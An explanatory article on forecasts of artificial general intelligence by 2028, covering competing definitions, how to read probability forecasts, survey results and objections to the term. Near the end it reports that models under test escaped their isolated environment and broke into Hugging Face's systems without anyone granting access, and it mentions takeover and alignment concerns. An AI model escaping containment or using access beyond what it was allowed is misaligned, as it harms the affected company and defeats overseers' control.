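# Forecasts of artificial general intelligence by 2028

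## What does it mean to forecast AGI by 2028?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds humans across most or all cognitive tasks, though researchers disagree about the exact threshold. A forecast of AGI by 2028 gives a probability that someone will have built such a system by then.

The boldest detailed forecast now in circulation comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group that models the pace of AI development. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The group calls this top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), meaning AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It also expects that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. A company would choose such a system over a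 team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The group assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". A report by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, influenced the group most. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounts for most of the speed-up.

If these dates are right, there is very little time to prepare. Lifland and colleagues think the companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher (make it reliably pursue the goals its developers intend), and that China could probably steal the method for training one. They therefore want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has also called for a pause and thinks AI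 systems could take over within six to twelve months. A government that expected AGI in 2040 could reasonably spend several years on legislation and safety research first.

Benjamin Todd gives another reason why the years around 2028 matter in *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, a guide for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that he updated in October 2026. He argues that AI has improved because companies keep adding computing power and researchers at exponential rates, which they cannot sustain much beyond 2030. By then, either AI will be good enough to pay for and carry out further progress, or progress will slow. Todd expects it to become clear which will happen between 2028 and 2032. If AI that can contribute to AI research has not appeared by then, he thinks the chance of it appearing in any given year will fall substantially.

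### How developers build and improve today's systems

A large language model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In *pretraining*, developers feed it text from the internet and have it predict the missing parts. An algorithm compares each prediction with the real text and adjusts the parameters to make similar predictions more accurate, repeating this over trillions of pieces of data. The network learns whatever patterns help it predict, including those of grammar and chemistry, without anyone programming them in. Historically, each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training has brought a steady gain across many tests. Researchers call this relationship a scaling law, though it is only an observed pattern.

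Pretraining alone produces a system that continues text, often strangely. Developers make it useful with *reinforcement learning*, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a good score. At first the scores came from human raters who picked the more helpful of several answers. Since 2024 a different version has driven much of the progress:

1. Give the model a problem with a checkable answer, such as a mathematical puzzle.
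2. Have it write out a chain of reasoning before it answers.
3. If the answer is correct, adjust the parameters to make reasoning of that sort more likely.
4. Repeat, and use the correct solutions as training material for the next model.

The method did not seem to work before 2023. Models made too many mistakes in individual steps of reasoning, so their chains of reasoning went wrong and produced too few correct answers to reinforce. Once the method did work, the gains were large. GPQA Diamond is a set of science questions that people with doctorates in the field can mostly answer and outsiders cannot. GPT-4 scored little better than random guessing on it in 2023. OpenAI trained o1 with this method in 2024, and o1 scored 70%, about the same as the specialists.

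The method needs a *verifiable task*, one whose result somebody can check quickly and reliably. Proofs qualify, as do programs that come with tests. But it may take years to find out whether a business strategy was any good. 80,000 Hours expects reinforcement learning to work in areas like strategy too, partly because judging a strategy is easier than devising one and AI can do some of the judging. It expects progress there to be slower and more expensive. How well reinforcement learning will work in these areas is one of the main uncertainties behind every AGI date in this debate.

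Developers can also give a model more computing power when someone uses it, by letting it reason for longer before it answers. GPT-4o could usefully reason for the equivalent of about a minute of human thought, and o1 for about an hour. The models that solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous questions in mathematics, produced over 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the process, which Todd equates to roughly a thousand years of human thinking.

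An *agent* is a model with tools and a memory. It makes a plan, takes an action such as running a program, stores the result, revises the plan and continues until it reaches the goal or gives up. Small errors add up quickly over many steps. If a task takes 20 steps and each succeeds 90% of the time, the whole task succeeds with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. At 99% per step the figure is 82%. This calculation assumes that any failed step ruins the task, so it underestimates the success rate of agents that can detect and fix their mistakes, but it helps explain why agents can go from seeming useless to seeming indispensable within months. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed coding agents and expected them to need another decade. Two months later, after trying newer ones, he reported never having felt so far behind as a programmer.

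Todd (2026) points out in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and agents have all kept producing gains so far. Forecasts of short timelines mostly assume that these gains will continue for another year or two.

### What AI can do in December 2026

AI is strongest where a computer can check the answer. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge made the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. *No. 035* (Torres, 2026) describes it as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The Lean community certified the proof the next day. Nobody yet has a version that a person could read through.

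The amount of human help varies widely. Alpöge spent months steering Claude through repeated attempts, while OpenAI got most of the 377 mathematical results it released in October from a single prompt each. People still choose the problems, suggest initial approaches and interpret the answers, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). These tasks are all part of a mathematician's job, so even a proof this important does not settle whether AI can do the job.

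*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety lab Redwood Research, predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time on programming projects that would take people years or even decades, provided the projects needed few new ideas and the results were easy to check. Agents have also spread into other office work. Ken Griffin, who runs one of the world's largest hedge funds, complained in January 2026 that AI output was garbage after the first few sentences. By May he was saying that agents did in hours or days what finance staff with master's degrees and doctorates had taken weeks or months to do.

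These peak results overstate what AI can do reliably. METR measures AI systems by their *time horizon*, the length of task they can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a human expert would need. In September 2026 the best models managed tasks of more than 16 hours at a 50% success rate, but only about three hours at 80%. The tasks also come from programming, AI research and cybersecurity, where AI does best. Most office jobs involve projects that last weeks or years, coordination with colleagues and unwritten goals. 80,000 Hours concludes that AI still cannot do most jobs, even leaving aside legal obstacles and slow adoption.

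New models also don't always improve on their predecessors in every respect. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was more intelligent than its predecessors but took "steps back on many forms of usefulness", and mostly kept using an Anthropic model.

### Doing the work, doing it cheaply and replacing the worker

People who argue about AGI and jobs often confuse three claims: that AI can do a piece of work, that it can do it for less than a person costs, and that it has replaced the people who did it.

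Lifland and colleagues make only the first claim, about capability, when they write of AI that "can" automate white-collar work. That claim could be true even if using the AI were absurdly expensive. 80,000 Hours estimates that a user could pay 100,000 times the normal price for extra reasoning and get abilities that would otherwise arrive two years later. That might be worth the price to a company with one crucial engineering problem, but not to one that wants to process invoices.

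Even cheap and capable AI replaces people only after firms have reorganised around it. The law may require a human signature, and customers may want to deal with a person. AI may also speed up only part of a job. If a programmer spends half the working week writing code and AI makes that half ten times faster, the whole job gets only about 1.8 times faster, because meetings and decisions about what to build take as long as before.

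Companies can also replace workers before AGI arrives. A company might swap its support staff for a chatbot that does the job worse but costs almost nothing. Employment levels are therefore weak evidence of whether AGI has arrived or is far off.

Some forecasters avoid the problem by defining milestones through a hypothetical choice. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) say that an Automated Coder exists once a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The company doesn't have to lay anyone off for the milestone to count.

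### How to read the numbers

A complete forecast names an event, a date, a probability and any conditions. Most forecasters have a spread of probabilities in mind but publish only one or two numbers from it, which causes a lot of confusion. Suppose a forecaster holds the following view in December 2026 (the figures are invented).

| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in this period | Chance that it has arrived by the end of the period |
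|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 18% | 18% |
| 2028 | 13% | 31% |
| 2029 | 12% | 43% |
| 2030 | 10% | 53% |
| 2031–2035 | 25% | 78% |
| 2036–2045 | 12% | 90% |
| Later or never | 10% | – |

The *mode*, the single most likely year, is 2027. (The 25% for 2031–2035 is spread over five years, at about 5% each.) The *median* falls in 2030, when the cumulative probability passes 50%. So the forecaster can truthfully call 2027 the most likely year for AGI while giving odds of more than four to one against it arriving that year.

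Several newspapers, including the Guardian and the Independent, have confused modal and median forecasts. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described in detail a scenario in which AI overtakes humans in 2027. That was their modal year, and their medians were somewhat later. When the group published new estimates months later, the newspapers compared the old mode with a new figure based on medians and reported a delay. Lifland tried to clear up the confusion in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI did move later, from 2028 in April 2025 to the end of 2030 in January 2026, but measuring from the 2027 mode adds about a year to the delay. His dates have since moved earlier again.

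A range of dates is more informative than a median. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead each gave the dates by which they thought an Automated Coder was 10%, 50% and 90% likely.

| Forecaster | 10% likely by | 50% likely by | 90% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
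| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three spreads have a long right tail because unforeseen obstacles can delay an invention for decades, but it cannot arrive earlier than now. The forecasters nearly agree on the earliest plausible date but differ by 40 years on the latest, which comparing their medians would not show.

The probabilities are imprecise. Todd puts roughly 40% on a fast scenario, in which AI has transformative effects within the next few years, but says the figure can move by 25 percentage points depending on the day. The gap between one person's 40% and another's 50% is therefore not very informative.

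The conditions attached to a forecast can change its probability considerably. Suppose someone sees a 50% chance of AGI by some date if nobody deliberately slows development, and a 20% chance of a slowdown long enough to rule that out. The overall probability is then 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The wording of the condition also matters. The August forecasts assume that development goes "as fast as is technically feasible", while Todd's 40% assumes only that there is no major pause. A law that delayed each new model by a few months would violate the August condition but probably not Todd's. If governments imposed the pause that Lifland and colleagues want, the absence of AGI in 2027 would not prove their forecast wrong.

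"By 2028" can mean before 2028, that is, by 31 December 2027, or by the end of 2028, a full year later. In the invented forecast above, the extra year raises the probability from 18% to 31%. 80,000 Hours reports that the length of task AI can complete now doubles every four months, and at that pace it would grow eightfold in the extra year. Redwood Research's author gives a little under 30% for the full automation of AI research and development by the end of 2028. This forecast is more cautious than it looks beside the 35–65% from Lifland and colleagues, because it allows a year more and covers one field of work instead of all of them.

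## What would count as matching humans at most cognitive work?

Researchers use "AGI" for thresholds that differ greatly in difficulty. Some compare an AI with an ordinary adult, others compare it with the best expert in every field, and a few also limit how much it may cost to run. People who agree about what an AI can do may therefore disagree about whether it is AGI.

According to METR's briefing *AGI*, one of the earliest definitions of the term appeared in a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud on nanotechnology and international security. Gubrud meant AI that rivals or surpasses the human brain in complexity and speed, and that could replace human intelligence in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". Most later definitions drop the comparison with the brain and compare AI with either people's mental abilities or the work people do.

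### Comparing AI with people's abilities

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, uses the term *Minimal AGI* for an artificial agent that can do the cognitive things people can typically do. It doesn't have to match exceptional people, so an agent that can't write a great novel might still qualify.

In 2023 Legg and other Google DeepMind researchers proposed a scale instead of a single threshold. A system's level depends on how well it performs across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Emerging AGI is about as good as an unskilled person. Competent AGI is at least as good as the median adult who has the relevant skill, Expert AGI reaches the 90th percentile of these skilled adults, Virtuoso AGI reaches the 99th, and Superhuman AGI outperforms everyone. The researchers placed the chatbots of the time, such as ChatGPT, at the Emerging level. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*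 (Aguilera Briones, 2026) notes that Competent AGI is the level closest to what most people had previously meant by AGI.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the bar at the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It measures this by adapting tests that psychologists use on people. It starts from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides intelligence into broad abilities based on a century of statistical work on how people's scores on different mental tests vary together. The paper uses ten of these abilities and weights them equally.

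| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

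Hendrycks and colleagues count only a score of 100% as AGI, and the total is a poor guide to how much work a model can do. An AI that could never store a lasting memory could still score 90%, yet it would forget each day what it had learned on the job the day before. The score can also understate ability. The mathematics tests stop at calculus and GPT-5 already had full marks, so a later model that could prove the Riemann hypothesis would gain no points for it. Hendrycks and colleagues say that they are measuring human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI, and that their score does not directly predict automation.

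François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, objects to measuring performance at all. According to *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026), he thinks developers can achieve good performance with enough training data. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. By that definition, a model that had practised on a million tax returns would get little credit for completing another one.

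Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on the definition used. Aguilera Briones tested the claim that existing AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks, using several families of definition and evidence from 2024 and 2025. Only definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Those based on human psychometrics or learning efficiency did not, and economic definitions were inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing labour. Aguilera Briones scored everything alone, so another person might classify some definitions differently.

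### Comparing AI with people's work

The best-known economic definition comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". METR prefers a stricter standard, under which AI must be able to take over nearly all non-physical work and do it as well as experts, even when a complicated project takes months.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) contains a more exact version. The institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI experts and skilled forecasters every month. In April and May 2026 it asked them about a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

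1. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms the professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
2. It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The word "every" makes this standard much harder to meet than beating top professionals at 90% of all non-physical work. An AI that met it in law, accounting and programming but not in air traffic control would fail. The institute counts AGI as having arrived once more than half of the panel agree that it has. A footnote in the institute's post describes the threshold as "top human performance" instead of the 90th percentile.

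Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which must equal top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, is even harder to achieve. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a 2024 post by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) turns it into a thought experiment in which the AI is brought back to the present day and given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It is TED-AI if it could then fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States.

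The AI only has to be able to do any tenth of those jobs at a time, using half of the country's computing power for AI. Doing all of them could therefore take up to five times as much computing power as the country has, and most remote workers might keep their jobs for a while because there were too few chips. The test also lets 5% of remote jobs remain beyond the AI's ability, so it is slightly easier than automating "all white-collar work", the description that Lifland and colleagues used in November 2026. The group uses "artificial superintelligence" for AI well beyond TED-AI, and defines it as AI whose lead over the best humans is twice as large as the best humans' lead over the median professional.

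Some people define the goal by its effects. Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly agreed on a threshold of $100 billion in profits, and Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella has suggested 10% economic growth. *Transformative AI* means AI that changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. These effects depend on adoption as well as capability. Sarma and colleagues point out that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 could both be right.

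### Milestones in AI research

The AI Futures Project mostly forecasts narrower milestones, because automating AI research could determine how soon all other capabilities arrive. One milestone is the *Automated Coder*, a coding AI that a company would give up its human engineers to keep. This test compares AI alone with people alone. People working with AI may be better than either, so a company could have an Automated Coder and still want to keep its engineers.

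AI could write most of a company's code without reaching this milestone. Suppose AI writes 95% of the code but engineers have to find its mistakes. If the company would progress faster with only the engineers than with only the AI, it does not have an Automated Coder. The group's model also limits the Automated Coder to 5% of the company's computing power.

A *Superhuman AI Researcher* must do all this and replace the researchers too. To do so, it needs what the AI Futures Project calls research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Its research taste must equal that of a company whose researchers are all as good as its best one, and it may use only 1% of the company's computing power for this part of the work.

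The group's earlier work set a higher bar, requiring a Superhuman AI Researcher to match the best researchers working 30 times faster and in 30 times the number. The easier definition therefore accounts for part of any difference between the group's old and new dates for this milestone.

Neither milestone requires any ability in law, sales or teaching. An AI could replace AI researchers and still fall short of TED-AI, for example because it handled images badly. The forecasters expect such an AI to help fix its own weaknesses quickly, but they say their conversion from research ability to general ability is very rough.

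### The choices hidden in "most economically valuable work"

Anyone testing a system against OpenAI's definition would first have to make several choices about how to interpret it. More recent definitions state some of these choices explicitly.

| Definition | Which humans? | How much work? | Cost limit | Physical work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | "Humans" | "Most" of what is economically valuable | None given | Not excluded |
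| LEAP panel | 90th percentile of professionals in 2025 | 90% of tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Five times human cost | Excluded |
| TED-AI | Top experts | 95% of US remote jobs | Limited computing power | Excluded |
| 2023 survey of AI researchers, task question | "Human workers" | Every task | Cheaper than humans | Not excluded |

Fletcher and Khan observe that "humans" could mean the best person at each task, a randomly chosen person or an average of all humanity. The difference is huge in skilled work. A randomly chosen adult cannot read an X-ray or draft a patent, so an AI could easily outperform that person and still be too bad for anyone to hire. In their survey *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025, first published in 2016), Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked about machines that could carry out most professions "at least as well as a typical human",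 without specifying whether the typical human had trained for the profession.

People also get better at their jobs when they have better tools. If the comparison is with workers who use the latest AI, the target rises with every new model. LEAP avoids this by fixing human performance at its 2025 level.

"Most" normally means more than half, but the thresholds in use run from 50% to 100%. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, uses the low end. An AI passes his "Economic Turing Test" for a job if an employer, after seeing it do the work, decides to hire it without knowing that it is an AI. Mann would call AI transformative once it could pass for half of all jobs, weighted by money. Going from 50% to 95% may take much longer than one would expect from the size of the gap, because the remaining work is whatever AI does worst.

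Mann's weighting matters because counting tasks, hours or wages gives different totals. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) counted tasks. To choose tasks for a survey of workers, it had GPT-4 judge 18,786 tasks from O\*NET, a database of US occupations, and pick those where a language model could save at least 10% of the time. GPT-4 picked 11,768, or 62.6%. That is most of the tasks, but saving a tenth of the time on a task is far from doing it. A simple count also gives a task that takes ten minutes a month the same weight as one that takes every afternoon, and splitting one listed task into two would change the percentage even if the work stayed the same.

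Researchers can also judge whole occupations instead of tasks. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes how Carl Frey and Michael Osborne asked AI experts which occupations machines could take over entirely, then trained a program to extend those judgements to other occupations. Other researchers have asked workers about each of their tasks separately. According to the review, judging whole occupations hides how much tasks vary within a job. However, a list of tasks may leave out the work of noticing which task needs doing next and fitting the results together.

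The charter sets no limit on cost and no standard of reliability. The choice of reliability standard makes a large difference in practice, because the tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time are much shorter than those they complete half the time. Even an 80% success rate would be far too low for payroll. An AI that outperforms people on average may also make rare mistakes that no competent person would make, and none of the definitions in the table limits how often these can occur.

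The charter does not exclude physical work either, so a literal reading might require robots that can build houses and care for patients. Most forecasters leave such work out, but the boundary is awkward because many jobs mix cognitive and physical work, as when a surgeon diagnoses a patient and then operates.

### One AI, four results

Suppose an economy has 100 workers who all work the same hours and do only cognitive work. Each of its four occupations consists of ten tasks. All the figures are invented.

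| Occupation | Workers | Pay per hour | Tasks the AI can do | Share of working hours those tasks take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribers | 2 | $20 | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| Clerks | 48 | $20 | 9 of 10 | 70% |
| Programmers | 30 | $50 | 7 of 10 | 40% |
| Managers | 20 | $100 | 6 of 10 | 20% |

The AI can do 32 of the 40 tasks, or 80%, so it easily passes a test that counts tasks. Those tasks take up 51.6% of all working hours, barely a majority. Together the 100 workers earn $4,500 an hour, but only $1,712 of that, or 38%, is for work the AI can do, so it fails a test that counts wages. The AI can fill a whole job only if it can do all ten of its tasks, which is true only for the two transcribers, or 2% of jobs.

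The AI could still eliminate many jobs that it cannot do in full. The task left to the clerks takes 30% of their time, equal to the work of 14.4 people. If the firm gave that task to 15 clerks and the other tasks to the AI, it would need 33 fewer clerks, assuming the amount of work stayed the same.

Suppose the AI costs $30 for each hour of human work it replaces. If it has to be cheaper than people, the tasks of clerks and transcribers no longer count, and its score falls from 32 tasks to 13. It would meet LEAP's cost limit, which allows up to $100 for work that a clerk does for $20, but it would fail LEAP's other condition because it can do fewer than 90% of the tasks of programmers and managers.

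Counting physical work changes the result again. If the economy also has 50 builders who earn $30 an hour, and the AI can do none of their ten tasks, the AI still passes when measured by tasks, with 64%. Its share of hours drops to 34%, and its share of wages to 29%.

### Why asking about tasks or occupations moved a forecast by 69 years

Forecasts have also differed greatly depending on whether the question was about tasks or jobs. In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They asked 1,714 of them about *high-level machine intelligence*, which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked 774 about *full automation of labour*, which arrives when, for any occupation, people could build machines that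 do it better and more cheaply than human workers. In both cases they told respondents to ignore jobs where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider whether automation was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it.

| Question | 10% likely by | 50% likely by |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 |

Each respondent gave three pairs, each with a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, so 2047 and 2116 are the medians of the combined forecasts, not of the individual answers.

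Respondents expected full automation of labour much later than high-level machine intelligence. This order is strange because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and full automation should arrive no later. Grace and colleagues had also found gaps of more than 60 years in their 2016 and 2022 surveys.

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows that the gap between tasks and occupations also appears in the raw answers, so the averaging did not create it. When respondents gave the number of years until a 50% probability, the median answer was 20 years for tasks and 70 years for occupations. When they gave the probability within 20 years, the median answer was 30% for tasks and 2% for occupations.

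Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the 69-year gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations, but they suggest several explanations. Before answering the question about all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that machines would be among the last to take over. Thinking about difficult cases may have made them more cautious. The largest group of their answers, 91 in all, fell under computing and mathematics, where AI is now strongest. Respondents may also have pictured more physical work when asked about occupations, or imagined firms actually replacing people, despite the instruction to ignore adoption. Only the question about tasks told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but this could explain the gap only if they otherwise expected a very large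 disruption.

Summaries of the survey often leave out these distinctions. Adamczewski found that people reported the date for tasks far more often than the date for occupations. He recommends combining the two questions. His own analysis, which also replaces the average of the forecasts with their median, gives a median of 2073, but he has very little confidence in that replacement. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment, which the question explicitly excluded. In one passage they also describe the 2047 result using Müller and Bostrom's wording, which sets a much easier standard by referring to most professions and a typical human.

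Both survey questions cover physical work such as plumbing as well as cognitive work such as accountancy, and both require machines to be cheaper than people, so neither date is a forecast for cognitive work alone. TED-AI could therefore exist well before either milestone, and a forecaster who expects it soon does not have to reject the survey's dates entirely. But developing the robots and lowering the running costs would have to take a very long time to account for the whole difference between 2027 and 2047.

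## Is AGI a meaningful label?

Some people trying to build AGI dislike the term. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "ridiculous and meaningless" in November 2023 and apologised for popularising it, according to Foundation Capital's *Decoding AGI*. Shortly before OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, he said on a podcast that AGI was an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Hermes's *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (2026). Days later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing for Astra by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has also called AGI a marketing term and prefers "powerful AI".

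Such remarks mix several objections to the term, and some of them are stronger than others.

### Nobody has agreed on a threshold

If people set the threshold for AGI in different places, they can't agree on whether a company has reached it. Aguilera Briones doubts that better evidence about AI will end the disagreement, citing the philosopher W. B. Gallie's idea that competent speakers could argue forever about a word like "art" because it both describes and praises. "Intelligence" is similar, since anyone who calls a system intelligent is also judging which abilities matter. When researchers claimed in 2023 to have seen "sparks" of AGI in an early model, their critics largely agreed with them about what the model had done but disputed whether it counted as general intelligence.

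Vague words can still have clear cases. The Industrial Revolution has no exact start date, but Britain was clearly not industrialised in 1650 and clearly was by 1900. Likewise, a pocket calculator is not AGI, while an AI that could do every remote job as well as the best person in that job would satisfy almost every definition in use. The best systems of 2026 fall between the two.

The vagueness of "AGI" matters most for short-range forecasts. Suppose AGI arrives anywhere from 2023 to 2035, depending on which reasonable threshold is used. A prediction of AGI by 2050 would be right under all of these thresholds, but a prediction of AGI by 2028 would be right under only some.

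The State of AI Report 2026, an annual review of the field, predicts "AGI 2027" but apparently doesn't define AGI, so nobody will be able to score the prediction. At the end of 2027, a supporter could cite Brockman and say it came true early, while a critic could list the jobs AI still can't do and say it failed.

A stated definition removes most of the problem. The LEAP panel's question, for example, states its conditions, and a majority of the panel decides whether a system has met them. Panellists may still disagree, but they will be applying the same test.

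### Abilities arrive at different times

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, doubts that AGI will be the next big breakthrough, according to Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026). AI's abilities are "jagged", meaning that it can be powerful in one respect and weak in another, and it may already be capable of dangerous things. If its abilities are this uneven, there may be no single moment at which AI becomes general.

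Jaggedness makes a forecast of AGI depend more on the threshold used to define it. Suppose cognitive work requires ten abilities, and AI reaches expert level at them in 2023, 2024, 2025, 2025, 2026, 2027, 2028, 2030, 2034 and 2041. AI then has most of the abilities in 2027, nine of them in 2034 and all of them in 2041. Each threshold gives a definite date, but the choice between them can move that date by 14 years. If all ten abilities had arrived within a year of each other, the choice would move it by a year at most.

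Jaggedness also means that some of the effects people associate with AGI will come before it. An AI could be an expert hacker years before it could manage a project, so a government that waited for AGI before acting would be late to respond to AI hacking.

### Would crossing the threshold change anything?

In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that if a company declared tomorrow that it had built AGI, by whatever definition, businesses and governments would have nothing to act on. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which made sense as a goal for the Manhattan Project because its explosion was unmistakable and it changed world politics at once. They expect neither to be true of AGI.

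One of Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons is that firms take decades to adopt a general-purpose technology. Another is that people confuse capability, a system's capacity to solve tasks correctly, with power, its ability to change the world around it. People determine how much power a system has by deciding what it may access and who supervises it, so Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that humanity must lose control once AI passes some level of capability.

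They also see a dilemma in defining the term. People care about AGI because of its effects, but nobody could apply a definition based on effects until years after a system's release. Recognising AGI on the day of its release requires a definition based on the system's properties, yet the same system can have very different effects depending on how people use it. Benchmark scores would make such a definition easy to apply, but would encourage developers to build systems that do well on the benchmark without being useful elsewhere.

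The release of Astra supports part of their case, because OpenAI changed it in response to a threshold much narrower than AGI. OpenAI's safety framework has a "critical" level for cybersecurity, at which a model can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that OpenAI determined Astra could reach this level, slowed the release to add safety tests, and gave only a small group of trusted testers access to its strongest abilities.

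Another event from the same summer counts against Narayanan and Kapoor. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had decided to give the models that access. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that better containment would have stopped them. But containment gets harder as models get better at breaking out, so a system's power depends partly on its capability.

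Their argument from slow adoption also has a gap, because AI could speed up AI research inside a single company before the rest of the economy adopts it. They doubt this would lead to runaway progress, because research also depends on computing power, costs and real-world data, and researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas. But they admit they could be wrong, and want early warning systems for self-improving AI. They add that such AI might come before AGI or long after it. If they are right about that, forecasters should pay more attention to milestones like the Automated Coder than to AGI.

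### Is human intelligence general?

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, objects to the word "general", because he thinks human intelligence is specialised too.

Any mind must be specialised, because it can learn only a tiny fraction of the possible rules for sorting what it sees. A grid of 20 by 20 squares, each black or white, can show 2⁴⁰⁰ different pictures, or about 10¹²⁰, and there are roughly 2 to the power of 10¹²⁰ ways to sort those pictures into two groups. Even if a complete description of a brain took 10²⁰ bits, which is a generous assumption, there could be at most 2 to the power of 10²⁰ different brains, so almost none of these sorting rules could ever be learned by anyone. The rules that people do learn, such as whether a picture shows a face, are an unusual selection.

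However, the same calculation applies to every physical machine, so nothing could be general if the word meant "able to learn anything". People normally use "general" to mean broad. In that sense, a person who can learn law, cookery and chess is more general than a program that can learn only chess. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence, which Fletcher and Khan describe, allows for degrees of breadth without mentioning humans. Under this definition, an agent is more intelligent if it can reach its goals in more kinds of environments.

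LeCun's objection is a good reason to say "human-level" instead of "general", but it is no reason to change the forecast dates, because the forecasts in this debate already compare AI with people.

### The view that AGI is already here

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks people confuse generality with high ability. The first large language models were barely articulate but could attempt almost anything, unlike a calculator, which is superhuman but only at arithmetic. He thinks learning to predict text was enough to give the models this breadth. This is why he and the AI researcher Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI had arrived, according to Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*.

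The best-known recent version of the claim appeared in the journal *Nature*. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, argue roughly as follows:

1. Humans have general intelligence. (Some people deny this, but the comment sets their view aside as too far from most discussion of AI.)
2. General intelligence comes in degrees, even among humans.
3. A fair comparison judges machines without a bias towards human ways of thinking.
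4. Current models show the flexible competence that Alan Turing was looking for when he proposed his test in 1950. In March 2025 people in a Turing test judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, and language models have also achieved high-level results in mathematics, science, programming and creative writing.
5. By reasonable standards, then, some AI systems are generally intelligent.

The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The difference matters for forecasts because a system could be broadly intelligent in their sense and still be unable to hold down most jobs. Accepting all five steps therefore doesn't settle when AI will do most cognitive work.

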